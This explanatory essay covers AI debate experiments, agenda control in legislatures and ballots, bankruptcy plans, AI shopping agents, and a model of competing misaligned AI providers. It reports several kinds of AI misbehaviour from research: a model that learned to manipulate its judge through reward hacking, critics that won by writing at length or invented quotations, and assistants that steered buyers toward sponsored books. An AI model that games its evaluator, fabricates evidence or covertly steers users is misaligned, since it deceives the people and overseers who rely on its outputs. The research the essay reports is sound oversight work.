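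According to Quanta Magazine, language models were still too weak for a real test of debate, so researchers tried a toy version. An image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were picked at random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them.

Later experiments mostly compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the early ones. In those, debate could beat consultancy when the debaters had read a passage that the judge couldn't see, but its advantage weakened when the judge could read it too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding the relevant lines for the judge.

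Arnesen, Rein and Michael found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that training debaters to win made judges 4 percentage points more accurate. They found no such benefit from training a lone consultant to persuade. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2025 talk that covers this work, also mentions that DeepMind found no benefit from debate on exam-style questions with no source text.

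#### Human judges

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten subjects in science and technology that few people know well. About half started with a false belief about the subject. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each making three short statements.

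Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group finished about 9 points higher, which is less than its own gain because it started lower. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The debate group's final accuracy was also not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

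Judges who were confident after a debate were right more often. Across two of the experiments, 61 percent of all judgments were right, compared with 74 percent of those where the judge reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. This could help someone with a veto, since she can keep the fallback whenever she is unsure. Weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more influence, raised group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

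*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports higher accuracy, 70.1 percent, for people judging controversial factual claims after a debate. Debate also outperformed consultancy for every type of judge in the study, human or AI.

#### AI judges

Results with AI judges are more mixed. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though this could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

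In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate raised that score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, and had no effect in the other two.

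Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and treated its view as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic was also free to agree, so the debate was less adversarial than the one Irving and his co-authors proposed.

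Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Fewer wrong acceptances matter more to a chooser than fewer wrong rejections if accepting a bad draft does more harm than rejecting a good one. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect.

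### Winning by persuading

One objection is that a debater who wants to win will try to be persuasive, which is not the same as being right. The same applies to any proposer competing for a private prize. Suppose an hour spent on a draft's substance raises the chooser's opinion of it by 1 point, and an hour spent on its presentation raises it by 2. A proposer who cares only about winning will spend every hour on presentation. More rivals or a larger prize may make him work longer, but he will still spend all his time on presentation.

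Debate partly addresses this problem. If both sides argue equally well, their polish cancels out and the judge can decide on the merits. But debate fails if one side's tricks work better than the other's, or if the truth takes longer to explain than the lie.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed both the problem and the partial answer. They trained a model to solve maths problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its solution correct. With no critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge. Partway through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or a critic. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

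In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. This limited the manipulation. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic, and stayed near its peak instead of declining. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed a little under half of the gap.

The critic was honest only as far as its incentives rewarded honesty. In early trials, the judge favoured long critiques, so the critic soon won almost every contest by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training without some such restriction is likely to lead to manipulation of the judge. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because it was rewarded more for finding fault. With a weaker judge, the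 critic invented quotations and falsely accused the author of misreading the question. Giving the author a chance to reply made this judge more accurate, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

A word limit may also leave an honest critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Honest persuasion was hard to learn in any case. When the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the *correct* verdict, it improved only slowly, although it could learn to recognise correct solutions itself.

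Better judges are harder to fool, but they can still be fooled. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested AI judges by adding meaningless padding to answers and by changing the order of the answers. The rate of bias towards padded answers was about 55 percent for a small model and 13 percent for the strongest judges. Changing the order reversed 32 percent of the small model's verdicts and 12 to 15 percent of the stronger models'. AI judges may also favour answers from models like themselves.

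Adding more judges of the same kind does little to correct this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues let panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate before giving a verdict. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong answer 8.6 percent of the time. When the panel mixed different models, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong answer 27.8 percent of the time.

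Even so, a chooser who can't judge the drafts is usually better off with a critic than with one persuasive author. The lone author did no better than debate in most of these comparisons, and in the maths experiment it did more damage the longer it trained. The exception is a chooser so weak that it accepts whatever the critic says, as may have happened with the smallest models.

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with a right answer so that the researchers could score the judges. Many drafts also involve a choice between values, such as how much a pension reform should take from the young to give to the old. A critic can show that the author's figures are wrong or that a clause has an effect the author hasn't mentioned, but neither side can prove how much the young should pay. The more persuasive rival may win on that question.

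## Which drafts reach the chooser

A rival draft doesn't help the chooser if she never sees it, or if she signs the first draft she reads. Many choosers depend on a gatekeeper, a party who decides which drafts they see. In a legislature, the gatekeeper may be a committee that schedules the bills, and for a shopper it may be an AI agent that does the searching. Who gains from the competition can depend on who may submit a draft, when they may submit it, and how the chooser picks among several.

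### Competing for a slot on the agenda

Legislatures have more bills than time to vote on them. In the US House of Representatives, the Rules Committee decides which bills reach the floor, and it knows what is in them. Čopič and Katz (2012), in *Auctioning off the Agenda*, treat this as an auction of slots for a vote. Their game has three stages:

1. The proposers write their drafts at the same time.
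2. A scheduler picks as many drafts as there are slots.
3. All the legislators vote on whether to adopt the chosen drafts or keep the fallback.

Suppose that five legislators, one of them the scheduler, are dividing 10 units, and there is one slot for a draft. If no draft passes, each gets 1 unit and the rest is wasted. A draft needs three votes, so a proposer must give 1 unit each to two legislators and satisfy the scheduler. If he kept any of the other 8 units for himself, a rival would offer the scheduler more, so the bidding stops when the scheduler gets all 8. Two other legislators get what the fallback would have given them, and the last two get nothing.

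A single chooser does just as badly if she sees only the draft that a gatekeeper forwards. For example, suppose two proposers can divide 10 units among themselves, the gatekeeper and the chooser. Each offers the chooser 1 unit, which is enough for her to accept, and uses the other 9 to compete for the gatekeeper's favour. The gatekeeper gets at least 7. If the chooser saw both drafts herself, she would get at least 8 from the same competition.

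Bribing a scheduler is usually illegal, but proposers can also win the scheduler's favor by offering policy the scheduler likes. In the line game, the fallback is 0, the chooser's ideal is 1, and competition between rivals at -1 and 3 gives her exactly 1. If a gatekeeper whose ideal is 1.8 forwards only the draft nearest that point, the rivals compete to be near 1.8 instead, and the chooser accepts the result because it is slightly closer to her ideal than 0 is. If the gatekeeper likes the fallback best, the fallback stays in place.

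Čopič and Katz conclude that a moderate scheduler can make extreme committees compete to be moderate, even if each committee has the sole right to write drafts on its own subject. This still requires somebody to choose a moderate scheduler.

Rivals may also compete before any draft exists. In *Multilateral Bargaining with Proposer Selection Contest* (Kim and Kim, 2020), three players spend money to become the proposer, and each player's chance equals their share of the total spending. The winner then proposes a division of the surplus, which needs two of the three votes to pass. If a rejection leaves everyone with nothing, theory predicts that each player spends two-ninths of the surplus, or two-thirds in total, and that the winner still offers the others nothing.

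Proposers in the experiment were more generous than that, but those who had spent more on winning tended to offer less. Offers also fell in the ultimatum game when Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles. When people compete for the right to be the only proposer, the chooser still gets only one draft.

### The cost of reading one more draft

Even without a gatekeeper, a chooser may see only one draft because reading another takes effort. In *A Model of Price Adjustment* (1971), the economist Peter Diamond showed that a small effort of this kind can cancel the effect of competition.

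Suppose a hundred proposers each offer the chooser a share of a 10-unit pie, and shares can be any fraction. She reads one draft for free, and each further draft takes 0.5 units of effort to read. She knows what proposers generally offer, but not what a particular draft offers until she reads it.

1. Suppose that everyone offers 8. If she reads a draft that offers 7.6, she can expect 8 from the next one, which is worth only 7.5 after the effort of reading it. She therefore accepts 7.6.
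2. Every proposer can work this out, so they all lower their offers to 7.6.
3. The next draft is now worth only 7.1 to her, so she would accept 7.2, and they all lower their offers again.
4. This continues until everyone offers what a sole proposer would, which is next to nothing.

No proposer gains by raising his offer again. A more generous offer costs him money with choosers who would have accepted the lower one, and it attracts no new choosers, because they learn about it only by reading it. This holds even with a thousand proposers, and for any reading cost above zero, including 0.01.

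If even the first draft took effort to read, the chooser wouldn't read it, because she would expect to gain nothing from it. Buyers in Diamond's model choose how much to buy, so they still benefit a little at the monopoly price and the market survives.

People follow this logic only partly. In Davis and Holt's *Consumer Search Costs and Market Performance* (1996), prices in a laboratory market rose when buyers had to pay to see them, but did not consistently reach the monopoly level. Real drafts also differ in how well they suit the chooser, which gives her a reason to read more than one.

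Opening several drafts at once is a more reliable remedy. If the chooser spends 0.5 units to receive two drafts together, each proposer knows that he has a rival, and they compete again. But she has to commit to this in advance. Once she expects every offer to be good, she will be tempted to save effort by reading only one, and proposers who foresee this will offer less. A purchasing department that requires three quotes for every order removes the temptation.

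### Exclusive periods in US bankruptcy

Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating while it settles its debts under a plan that its creditors vote on. For the first 120 days, only the company may file a plan. If it does, it has until day 180 to win the creditors' acceptance. Judges can extend these periods, though since 2005 only to 18 and 20 months. Once the company's exclusive right to file ends, any creditor or shareholder may file a rival plan.

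Suppose a company is worth 100 if it keeps operating and 70 if it is broken up, and it owes 120. Its creditors rank ahead of its shareholders, so they are entitled to all 100. But while the company is the only proposer, it can offer them 75 and leave 25 for the shareholders. The creditors may accept, because refusing risks a long delay or a break-up.

The Supreme Court decided a case of this kind in 1999, *Bank of America v. 203 North LaSalle Street Partnership*. The bank had lent $93 million against 15 floors of a Chicago office building that were by then worth about $54.5 million. During the exclusive period, the partnership that owned the floors filed a plan that let its partners keep them by putting in about $6 million over five years. The bank would get roughly 16 percent of the $38.5 million that the property didn't cover. Keeping the property would spare the partners about $20 million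 in taxes, so they might well have paid more if others could have bid against them.

The Court rejected the plan because it gave the old owners an exclusive opportunity, with no rival bids and no market test of the price. It did not decide whether letting others bid for the ownership would be enough, or whether they must also be allowed to file their own plans.

The bankruptcy of ASARCO, a copper company, shows how rival plans can benefit creditors. ASARCO's managers backed a sale to Sterlite, an Indian firm, while its Mexican parent, Grupo México, filed a competing plan. Both sides raised their offers during 2009, and the court confirmed the parent's plan, which paid the creditors in full. The parent had an unusually strong reason to compete, because a court had ordered it to return shares worth billions of dollars to ASARCO, and its plan ended that claim. Creditors in other bankruptcies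 can't count on a rival with so much at stake.

When there are several plans, a creditor may accept more than one and say which it prefers. The judge can confirm only one, and must consider the preferences of creditors and shareholders. Letting creditors accept several plans avoids a split vote but gives the judge some of a gatekeeper's power.

*The Changing Nature of Chapter 11*, by Bharath, Panchapagesan and Werner, found that shareholders received something before creditors had been paid in full in about 75 percent of large bankruptcies before 1990, but in only 9 percent between 2000 and 2005. The fall came before Congress capped the exclusive period, so the cap can't explain it. The study points instead to the lenders who finance companies during bankruptcy and can attach conditions to the money. Those creditors gained bargaining power without writing a plan, by controlling what would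 happen if the company ran out of cash.

An exclusive period can help creditors by giving managers a reason to file early and to work on a plan without fear that a rival will make it worthless. The danger is repeated extensions, because each one worsens the fallback for creditors waiting for their money.

### The Swiss counter-proposal

In Switzerland, a group that collects 100,000 signatures in 18 months can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment. Parliament can't change the group's text, but it may put a counter-proposal on the same ballot. Either draft needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons to pass.

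Parliament has an advantage because it writes its counter-proposal after the initiative. Suppose the median voter's ideal is 1, the fallback is 0, and parliament would rather change nothing. If the initiative is at 1.8, a counter-proposal at 0.3 can beat it because 0.3 is closer to the median voter's ideal. Against an initiative at 1.2, parliament has to propose about 0.9 to win. A sponsor who foresees this does best to propose 1, even if his own ideal is 3.

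This works only if the voting rule picks the draft that voters prefer, and until 1987 the Swiss rule often didn't. Voters could say yes to the initiative or to the counter-proposal, but not to both. Suppose that they rank the options like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Initiative | Counter-proposal | Fallback |
| 30% | Counter-proposal | Initiative | Fallback |
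| 40% | Fallback | Counter-proposal | Initiative |

Each draft gets 30 percent and both fail, although 60 percent of voters prefer either one to the fallback. A parliament that wanted no change could therefore write a counter-proposal just to divide the reformers. In 1986, about one voter in six backed an initiative to fund culture and about 39 percent backed the counter-proposal. Both failed, although together their supporters made up more than half of the voters.

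Since 1987, voters have been able to say yes to both drafts. A deciding question asks which one they would prefer if both pass. In the example, each draft now gets 60 percent. Voters who oppose both drafts can still answer the deciding question, so the counter-proposal wins it by 70 to 30. If the people prefer one draft and the cantons the other, the draft with the larger sum of popular and cantonal percentages wins.

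Voters approve only about one initiative in ten, so sponsors have good reason to settle for a moderate counter-proposal. In 2018, the sponsors of an initiative to promote cycling withdrew it in favour of parliament's milder text, which passed with about 74 percent of the vote. In 2010, however, voters approved an initiative for the automatic deportation of foreigners convicted of certain crimes and rejected a counter-proposal that would have left more room to consider each case.

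These cases don't show how much voters gain on average from a second draft, because parliament decides when to write one. Nobody else can add a third draft to the ballot in response.

### Five insurance initiatives in California

California doesn't reserve the right of reply for its legislature. In 1988, anyone with about 372,000 signatures could put a new law on the ballot. Car insurance had become very expensive, and that November voters faced five rival initiatives:

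| Proposition | Main backers | Main proposal | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | Discounts for good drivers | 41% |
| 101 | An insurance firm and a state legislator | Lower premiums, with limits on injury claims | 13% |
| 103 | Voter Revolt, a consumer group | A 20% cut in premiums and state approval of increases | 51% |
| 104 | The insurance industry | No-fault insurance | 25% |
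| 106 | The insurance industry | A cap on lawyers' fees | 47% |

The insurers spent more than $60 million on the campaign and Voter Revolt about $3 million, yet only Voter Revolt's measure passed. Insurers fought it in court for years but eventually refunded more than $1 billion. The measure's effect on later premiums is less clear, because a 1988 court decision had also cut insurers' costs by limiting lawsuits against them.

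Open entry helped voters here because one entrant was on their side. Three more measures from the insurers would have added to voters' reading without giving them a better option.

Surprisingly, voters coped with five long and technical measures. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) examines a simpler case, where one proposer faces voters who know the fallback but not what the draft contains. If they learn nothing more, he proposes the policy he likes best, because a concession that voters can't see wins no votes.

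Voters can infer something about how far a draft would move policy from the cost of getting it on the ballot. Suppose that cost is as bad for the proposer as a policy shift of 0.6. He will accept it only to move policy by more than 0.6, so a voter whose ideal policy is within 0.3 of the fallback can safely vote no without reading the draft. Voters can also learn the direction of the change from a trustworthy endorsement.

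Voters had such clues in 1988. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader supported Proposition 103, and the insurers campaigned hard against it. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Lupia reports an exit poll in Los Angeles County. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew where the insurers stood voted much like well-informed voters. With rival drafts, a chooser who can't judge the content can still learn from each sponsor's opposition to the others.

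Californians could vote yes to as many measures as they liked, so the drafts didn't split the vote as they had in Switzerland. If two conflicting measures both pass, the one with more yes votes prevails. This rule can select the measure that most voters like less. Suppose 20 percent of voters approve only measure A, 15 percent approve only B, 40 percent approve both but prefer B, and 25 percent reject both. A prevails by 60 percent to 55, although at least 55 percent of voters prefer B and would have chosen it in a deciding question.

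Voters can also lose both drafts. In June 1988, Californians approved two rival measures on campaign finance. The state's Supreme Court ruled that only the more popular one could take effect, and federal courts struck down most of it.

The rules in the three places compare as follows:

| | Who may write a rival draft | When | How one draft wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 11 | Any creditor or shareholder | After the exclusive period | Creditors may accept several, and the judge confirms one |
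| Switzerland before 1987 | Parliament | After reading the initiative | Voters could approve only one |
| Switzerland since 1987 | Parliament | After reading the initiative | Voters may approve both and answer a deciding question |
| California | Anyone with enough signatures | Before the ballot closes | Voters may approve several, and the most yes votes prevail |

Californian sponsors had to finalize their texts before collecting signatures, so they couldn't improve their offers in response to each other, as the bidders for ASARCO did. A chooser does best when rivals can enter freely and revise their drafts, and when she can accept several and then say which she prefers.

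### AI agents that choose among offers

The evidence so far that AI agents solve Diamond's problem is less encouraging than their speed would suggest. An agent can read a hundred offers in the time a person needs for one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft Research, simulates a market in which AI agents buy from other agents that represent restaurants or building contractors. The buying agent's instructions are to find the cheapest business that meets all of a customer's requirements, such as a certain dish and live music. It searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

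All the models tested accepted the first offer to arrive 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely took the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first. This does no harm when all the offers are equally good, but a business that expects it gains more from replying quickly than from lowering its price, just as Diamond's sellers gain nothing from offering a better deal.

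Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists led the agents to contact unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the three best matches had already been picked out for them.

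Some later tests of how agents compare offers side by side are more reassuring. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order changed. Five models, all small, took the first-listed hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time. Whoever orders the list for those five can steer their customers' bookings and could auction the top slot. Shuffling the list would prevent that, but the agent would then be booking hotels at random. The other 23 models chose by what the hotels offered, although two of them largely ignored price.

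A chooser who reads every offer may still fail to use one to improve another. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent sold a product to one of three AI buyers with hidden budgets. The buyers' opening offers were all similarly low, and the seller could send only a limited number of messages. With high reasoning, GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all the buyers, but only 38 percent of its deals were with the one who could pay most, barely better than picking at random. Its deals captured 18 percent of the gap between the product's cost and its list price.

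Liu and colleagues then trained a much smaller model by rewarding it for profit. It learned to hold out for the list price with each buyer and see who raised their bid. It sold to the richest buyer in 99.5 percent of its deals and captured 70 percent of the gap. Training can therefore fix a model's failure to play rivals off against each other, at least where success is as easy to measure as profit.

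### When the agent becomes the gatekeeper

A person who lets an AI compare drafts and reads only the one it recommends makes the AI a gatekeeper. As in an agenda auction, the proposers then have reason to write for the AI rather than for her.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a seller can gain by adding one sentence to a product's description. They showed AI models pairs of closely matched products, added the sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For headphones, with GPT-4o, a claim to be the best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers, offset a 13 percent higher price, and a recommendation from "audio experts" offset a 20 percent higher one. With Claude Sonnet, the same sentences offset less than 2 percent each.

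The order of the list mattered less. GPT-4o picked the first product 56 percent of the time, and about 65 percent when the descriptions gave it little other basis for choosing. Order can also affect AI models that judge texts. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order decided 40 percent of the choices in the median run.

An agent may also have preferences that its user doesn't share. Kireyev found that, given the same hotel choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Neither is wrong in itself, since some travellers prefer a better room. But if a traveller hasn't said what she wants, the agent chooses by its own preferences, and hotels will compete to satisfy those.

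The company that runs the agent may also have its own aims. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied people choosing an e-book with an AI shopping assistant, in two experiments with 2,012 people according to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). Many more people picked randomly chosen sponsored books when the assistant actively promoted them than when the books had ordinary placement in search results. When offered a dollar in place of their book, the buyers were not significantly less likely to keep it, so it is unclear whether they were worse off.

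A poor gatekeeper can be hard to spot, because someone who sees only the final deal has nothing to compare it with. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded goods for the company's employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with weaker agents got worse prices and didn't realize it.

A chooser can limit an agent's power to screen drafts without reading every draft herself. She can set a deadline and have the agent open all the drafts together, so that proposers gain nothing by submitting first. She can state her priorities in advance and read a few of the drafts the agent rejected. She could also ask a second agent to choose from the same drafts, though the second agent may well make the same mistakes.

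## Several misaligned AI providers and one user

Asking a second AI system to check the first is useful only if the two systems are biased in different ways. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026, first posted September 2025), Collina, Goel and colleagues work out how different they have to be. Their main result is that a user who consults several AI systems whose providers all have their own aims can do almost as well as with a provider who shares her aims exactly. This holds if some weighted average of the providers' aims is close to hers and each provider responds to what the others offer.

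Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems that drug companies have built or sponsored. Suppose there are three companies with one drug each. Each company values a prescription at its benefit to the patient, plus 0.3 if the drug is its own. Averaging the three companies' values gives every drug the same bonus of 0.1, so the drugs rank in the same order as they do for the doctor.

The biases cancel only because every prescription is for one of the three drugs. If some patients need no drug, the average is biased by 0.1 towards prescribing one, and weighting the companies differently can't remove that bias.

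### Who moves when

The model has five steps:

1. Every provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its AI system will reply at any point in any conversation. All the providers do this at the same time. This step represents training a model and releasing it.
2. The user learns how each system behaves. She then decides how to question the systems and how to act on their answers.
3. The facts of the case arise. She sees some of them, such as the patient's symptoms, and the systems see others, such as patterns in medical records.
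4. She has a separate, private conversation with each system, for a limited number of rounds.
5. She acts. Everyone's utility depends only on her action and the facts.

The first step lets each provider decide in advance what the user can learn from it, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor did with the judge. The last step means that providers care only about the outcome. A provider earns no subscription fee or other private reward for being the one the user listens to.

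### An average that nobody computes

The condition on the providers' aims is called market alignment. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the facts are y, and let U with subscript i be the utility of provider i. All utilities run from 0 to 1. Market alignment holds with error ε if there are weights w, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

$$\left|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

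for every action and every possible set of facts. Nobody has to know the weights or calculate the average. It only has to exist.

The line game shows what this requires. Suppose that the user's ideal is 1, the providers' ideals are -1 and 3, and everyone's loss grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal. These utilities fall outside the 0-to-1 scale, but that changes only the units:

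| Outcome | Provider at -1 | Provider at 3 | Average of the two | User at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1 | -9 | -5 | -1 |
| 1 | -4 | -4 | -4 | 0 |
| 2 | -9 | -1 | -5 | -1 |
| 3 | -16 | 0 | -8 | -4 |

The average is always 4 below the user's utility, so with equal weights and a c of 4, the error is zero. In general, a weighted average of squared losses differs only by a constant from the squared loss of someone whose ideal is the weighted average of the ideals. Market alignment therefore holds with zero error whenever the user's ideal lies between those of two providers. This is the same bracketing condition under which a chooser got her ideal when rivals wrote drafts. Ideals of -50 and 3 also satisfy it, with about 96 percent of the weight on the provider at 3.

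If both providers' ideals are 3, every weighted average of them is also 3, and adding a hundred more providers at 3 would not change this. The smallest possible error over outcomes from 0 to 2 is then 4. The theorem below bounds the user's loss by twice the error, which is 8, but she can lose at most 1 over that range, so the bound is uninformative here.

When there are several issues, the providers' ideals have to surround the user's. Two providers can do this on one issue, but two issues generally need at least three providers, and ten issues need eleven. Suppose that each provider's bias is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one and is independent of the others', though independence is doubtful. The ideals of six providers would then surround hers 97 percent of the time on one issue, 81 percent on two and only 3 percent on five.

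Market alignment is sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary. If losses grow in proportion to distance rather than its square, the average loss of providers with ideals at -1 and 3 is the same everywhere between those points, so it doesn't identify the user's ideal. But the two providers would still undercut each other until both proposed 1, the user's ideal.

### Why some provider would break ranks

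Let V be the utility that the user would get from a single provider who shared her aims exactly. By the theorem, she gets at least V − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium among the providers.

For example, suppose V is 0.9 and the error is 0.05, so the theorem guarantees her 0.8. The proof shows that she can't be getting only 0.75:

1. Any provider could switch to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. She would then get at least 0.9, since she could ignore everyone else. Her utility would rise by at least 0.15.
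2. Apart from the constant, the weighted average of the providers' utilities is within 0.05 of hers both before and after the switch. The two errors can cancel at most 0.1 of her gain, so the average rises by at least 0.05.
3. A weighted average can't rise unless at least one of the utilities in it rises. At least one provider would therefore be better off if she had the aligned advice.
4. That provider can give it to her by making the switch. It would do so, which means that the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

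A provider has reason to give the user honest advice when the others don't if it prefers what she would do with that advice to what she is doing now, even if it doesn't care about her.

The last step works only if the switch has the same effect whichever provider makes it. Otherwise, A and B might each gain if the other became honest but not if they did so themselves, so neither would switch. Collina and colleagues show that this problem can't arise if honest advice from one provider is enough to tell the user which action is best, because she then takes that action whoever told her. It could arise if conversations are too short for honest advice to identify the best action.

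Another version of the theorem lets the user make mistakes. She reports her honest estimates in every round, and at the end she picks better actions more often than worse ones, following the logit rule. If there are n actions and λ measures how reliably she picks the better ones, her mistakes lower her expected utility by at most ln(n)/λ. With ten actions and a λ of 50, this bound is about 0.05.

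This version also assumes that what she knows and what the AI systems know are substitutes, meaning that each adds less once the other is known. Even then, the proof's formula requires about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee with 99 percent confidence that her estimates for two actions are within 0.1 of the truth. This is a worst case, and real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

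### Trying several and keeping one

An employer might test several AI systems and then sign a contract with one. In this version of the model, the user evaluates every system, picks the one that gives her the highest average utility, and never consults the others.

The user is again guaranteed at least V − 2ε, and the proof no longer requires that honest advice reveal her best action. If she is getting less than this, she will choose any provider that switches to the aligned rule. She then uses only that rule, so the outcome is the same whichever provider switches.

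Consulting fewer AI systems gives the user a firmer guarantee. In the model, she loses little by doing this because all the systems see the same facts. When they know different things, she loses whatever the systems she rejected could have told her.

### Rivals who ignore each other

A balanced set of advisers isn't enough. Suppose a judge wants every verdict to be right, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor gains from any conviction and a defence lawyer from any acquittal, and each gains more if the verdict is right. Collina and colleagues choose the numbers so that the advisers' utilities add up exactly to the judge's.

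Now suppose each adviser acts as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information would convict everyone. The lawyer presents evidence that groups all the innocent defendants with half of the guilty ones. Half of that group is innocent, which is just enough for the judge to acquit the whole group. Her verdicts are right in two-thirds of cases, the same as if she had convicted everyone without listening to either adviser.

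Once the advisers take each other into account, the prosecutor gains by exposing the guilty defendants in the lawyer's group, and the judge gets every case right. A user therefore can't rely on AI systems with opposite biases if each provider designs its system without considering the others.

### Do averages of AI systems come close to people?

The first experiments tested whether a weighted average of many AI systems can match a user more closely than any single system does. For moral judgments, they used 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. GPT-4.1-mini played the user, instructed to judge each scenario as an everyday person would and score it from 0 to 100. The providers were 100 personas made by rewording those instructions. For films, the average human rating in the MovieLens dataset stood in for the user, and the providers were 100 versions of an ordinary film viewer.

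With all 100 personas, the best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52 percent below that of the best single persona on ETHICS, and about 75 percent below it on MovieLens. The researchers measured the error on data they hadn't used to fit the weights, so overfitting doesn't explain these gains. The best combination gave weight to only about 18 personas for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens. A simple average did badly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single persona.

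The researchers repeated the test with more varied personas, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and fans of six film genres, and got similar results.

These figures make the condition look easier to meet than it is. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, since a 75 percent fall in squared error only halves the typical error. More importantly, the theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and facts, while these figures are averages, which can be small even when a few errors are large. The ETHICS test also used the same model with different instructions for the user and the providers, which is very different from having several companies with their own aims.

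The third test used OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built from Pew surveys of Americans. It contains individual people's answers to questions on subjects such as gender, race and climate, along with the answers of nine language models. Collina and colleagues sampled 50 people from each survey and tried to match each person's answers with a weighted combination of the models' answers. The best combination was consistently closer than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models. But the models date from 2023 or earlier and weren't competing for users, so this is evidence about the condition, not about the effects of competition.

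### Simulated competition

The researchers simulated competition among up to six providers in the version where the user keeps only one. Each provider starts with the rule that suits it best, and the user picks the one she likes most. A provider she hasn't picked may then switch to any rule that both it and the user prefer to the current one. This continues until no provider wants to switch.

One of their test cases shows how far this process can push the providers. There are three situations and five providers. In each situation, one action is worth 0.92 to the user and 0.95 to one provider, but only 0.10 to the other four. A compromise is worth 0.78 to the user and 0.70 to every provider. If the situations are equally likely, the average utilities are:

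| When the user takes her best action | User | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | Provider 3 | Providers 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, always the compromise | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| In situation 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| In situations 1 and 2 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| In all three | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

All five providers would be better off if the user always took the compromise. But provider 1 gains by recommending her best action in situation 1, provider 2 then gains by also recommending her best action in situation 2, and provider 3 gains by adding her best action in situation 3. She ends up with the best advice possible, and every provider is worse off than at the start.

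Market alignment doesn't hold in this case, because every weighted average of the five providers' utilities is higher for the compromise than for the user's best actions. The result depends instead on the fact that, in each situation, some provider gains a little by siding with her.

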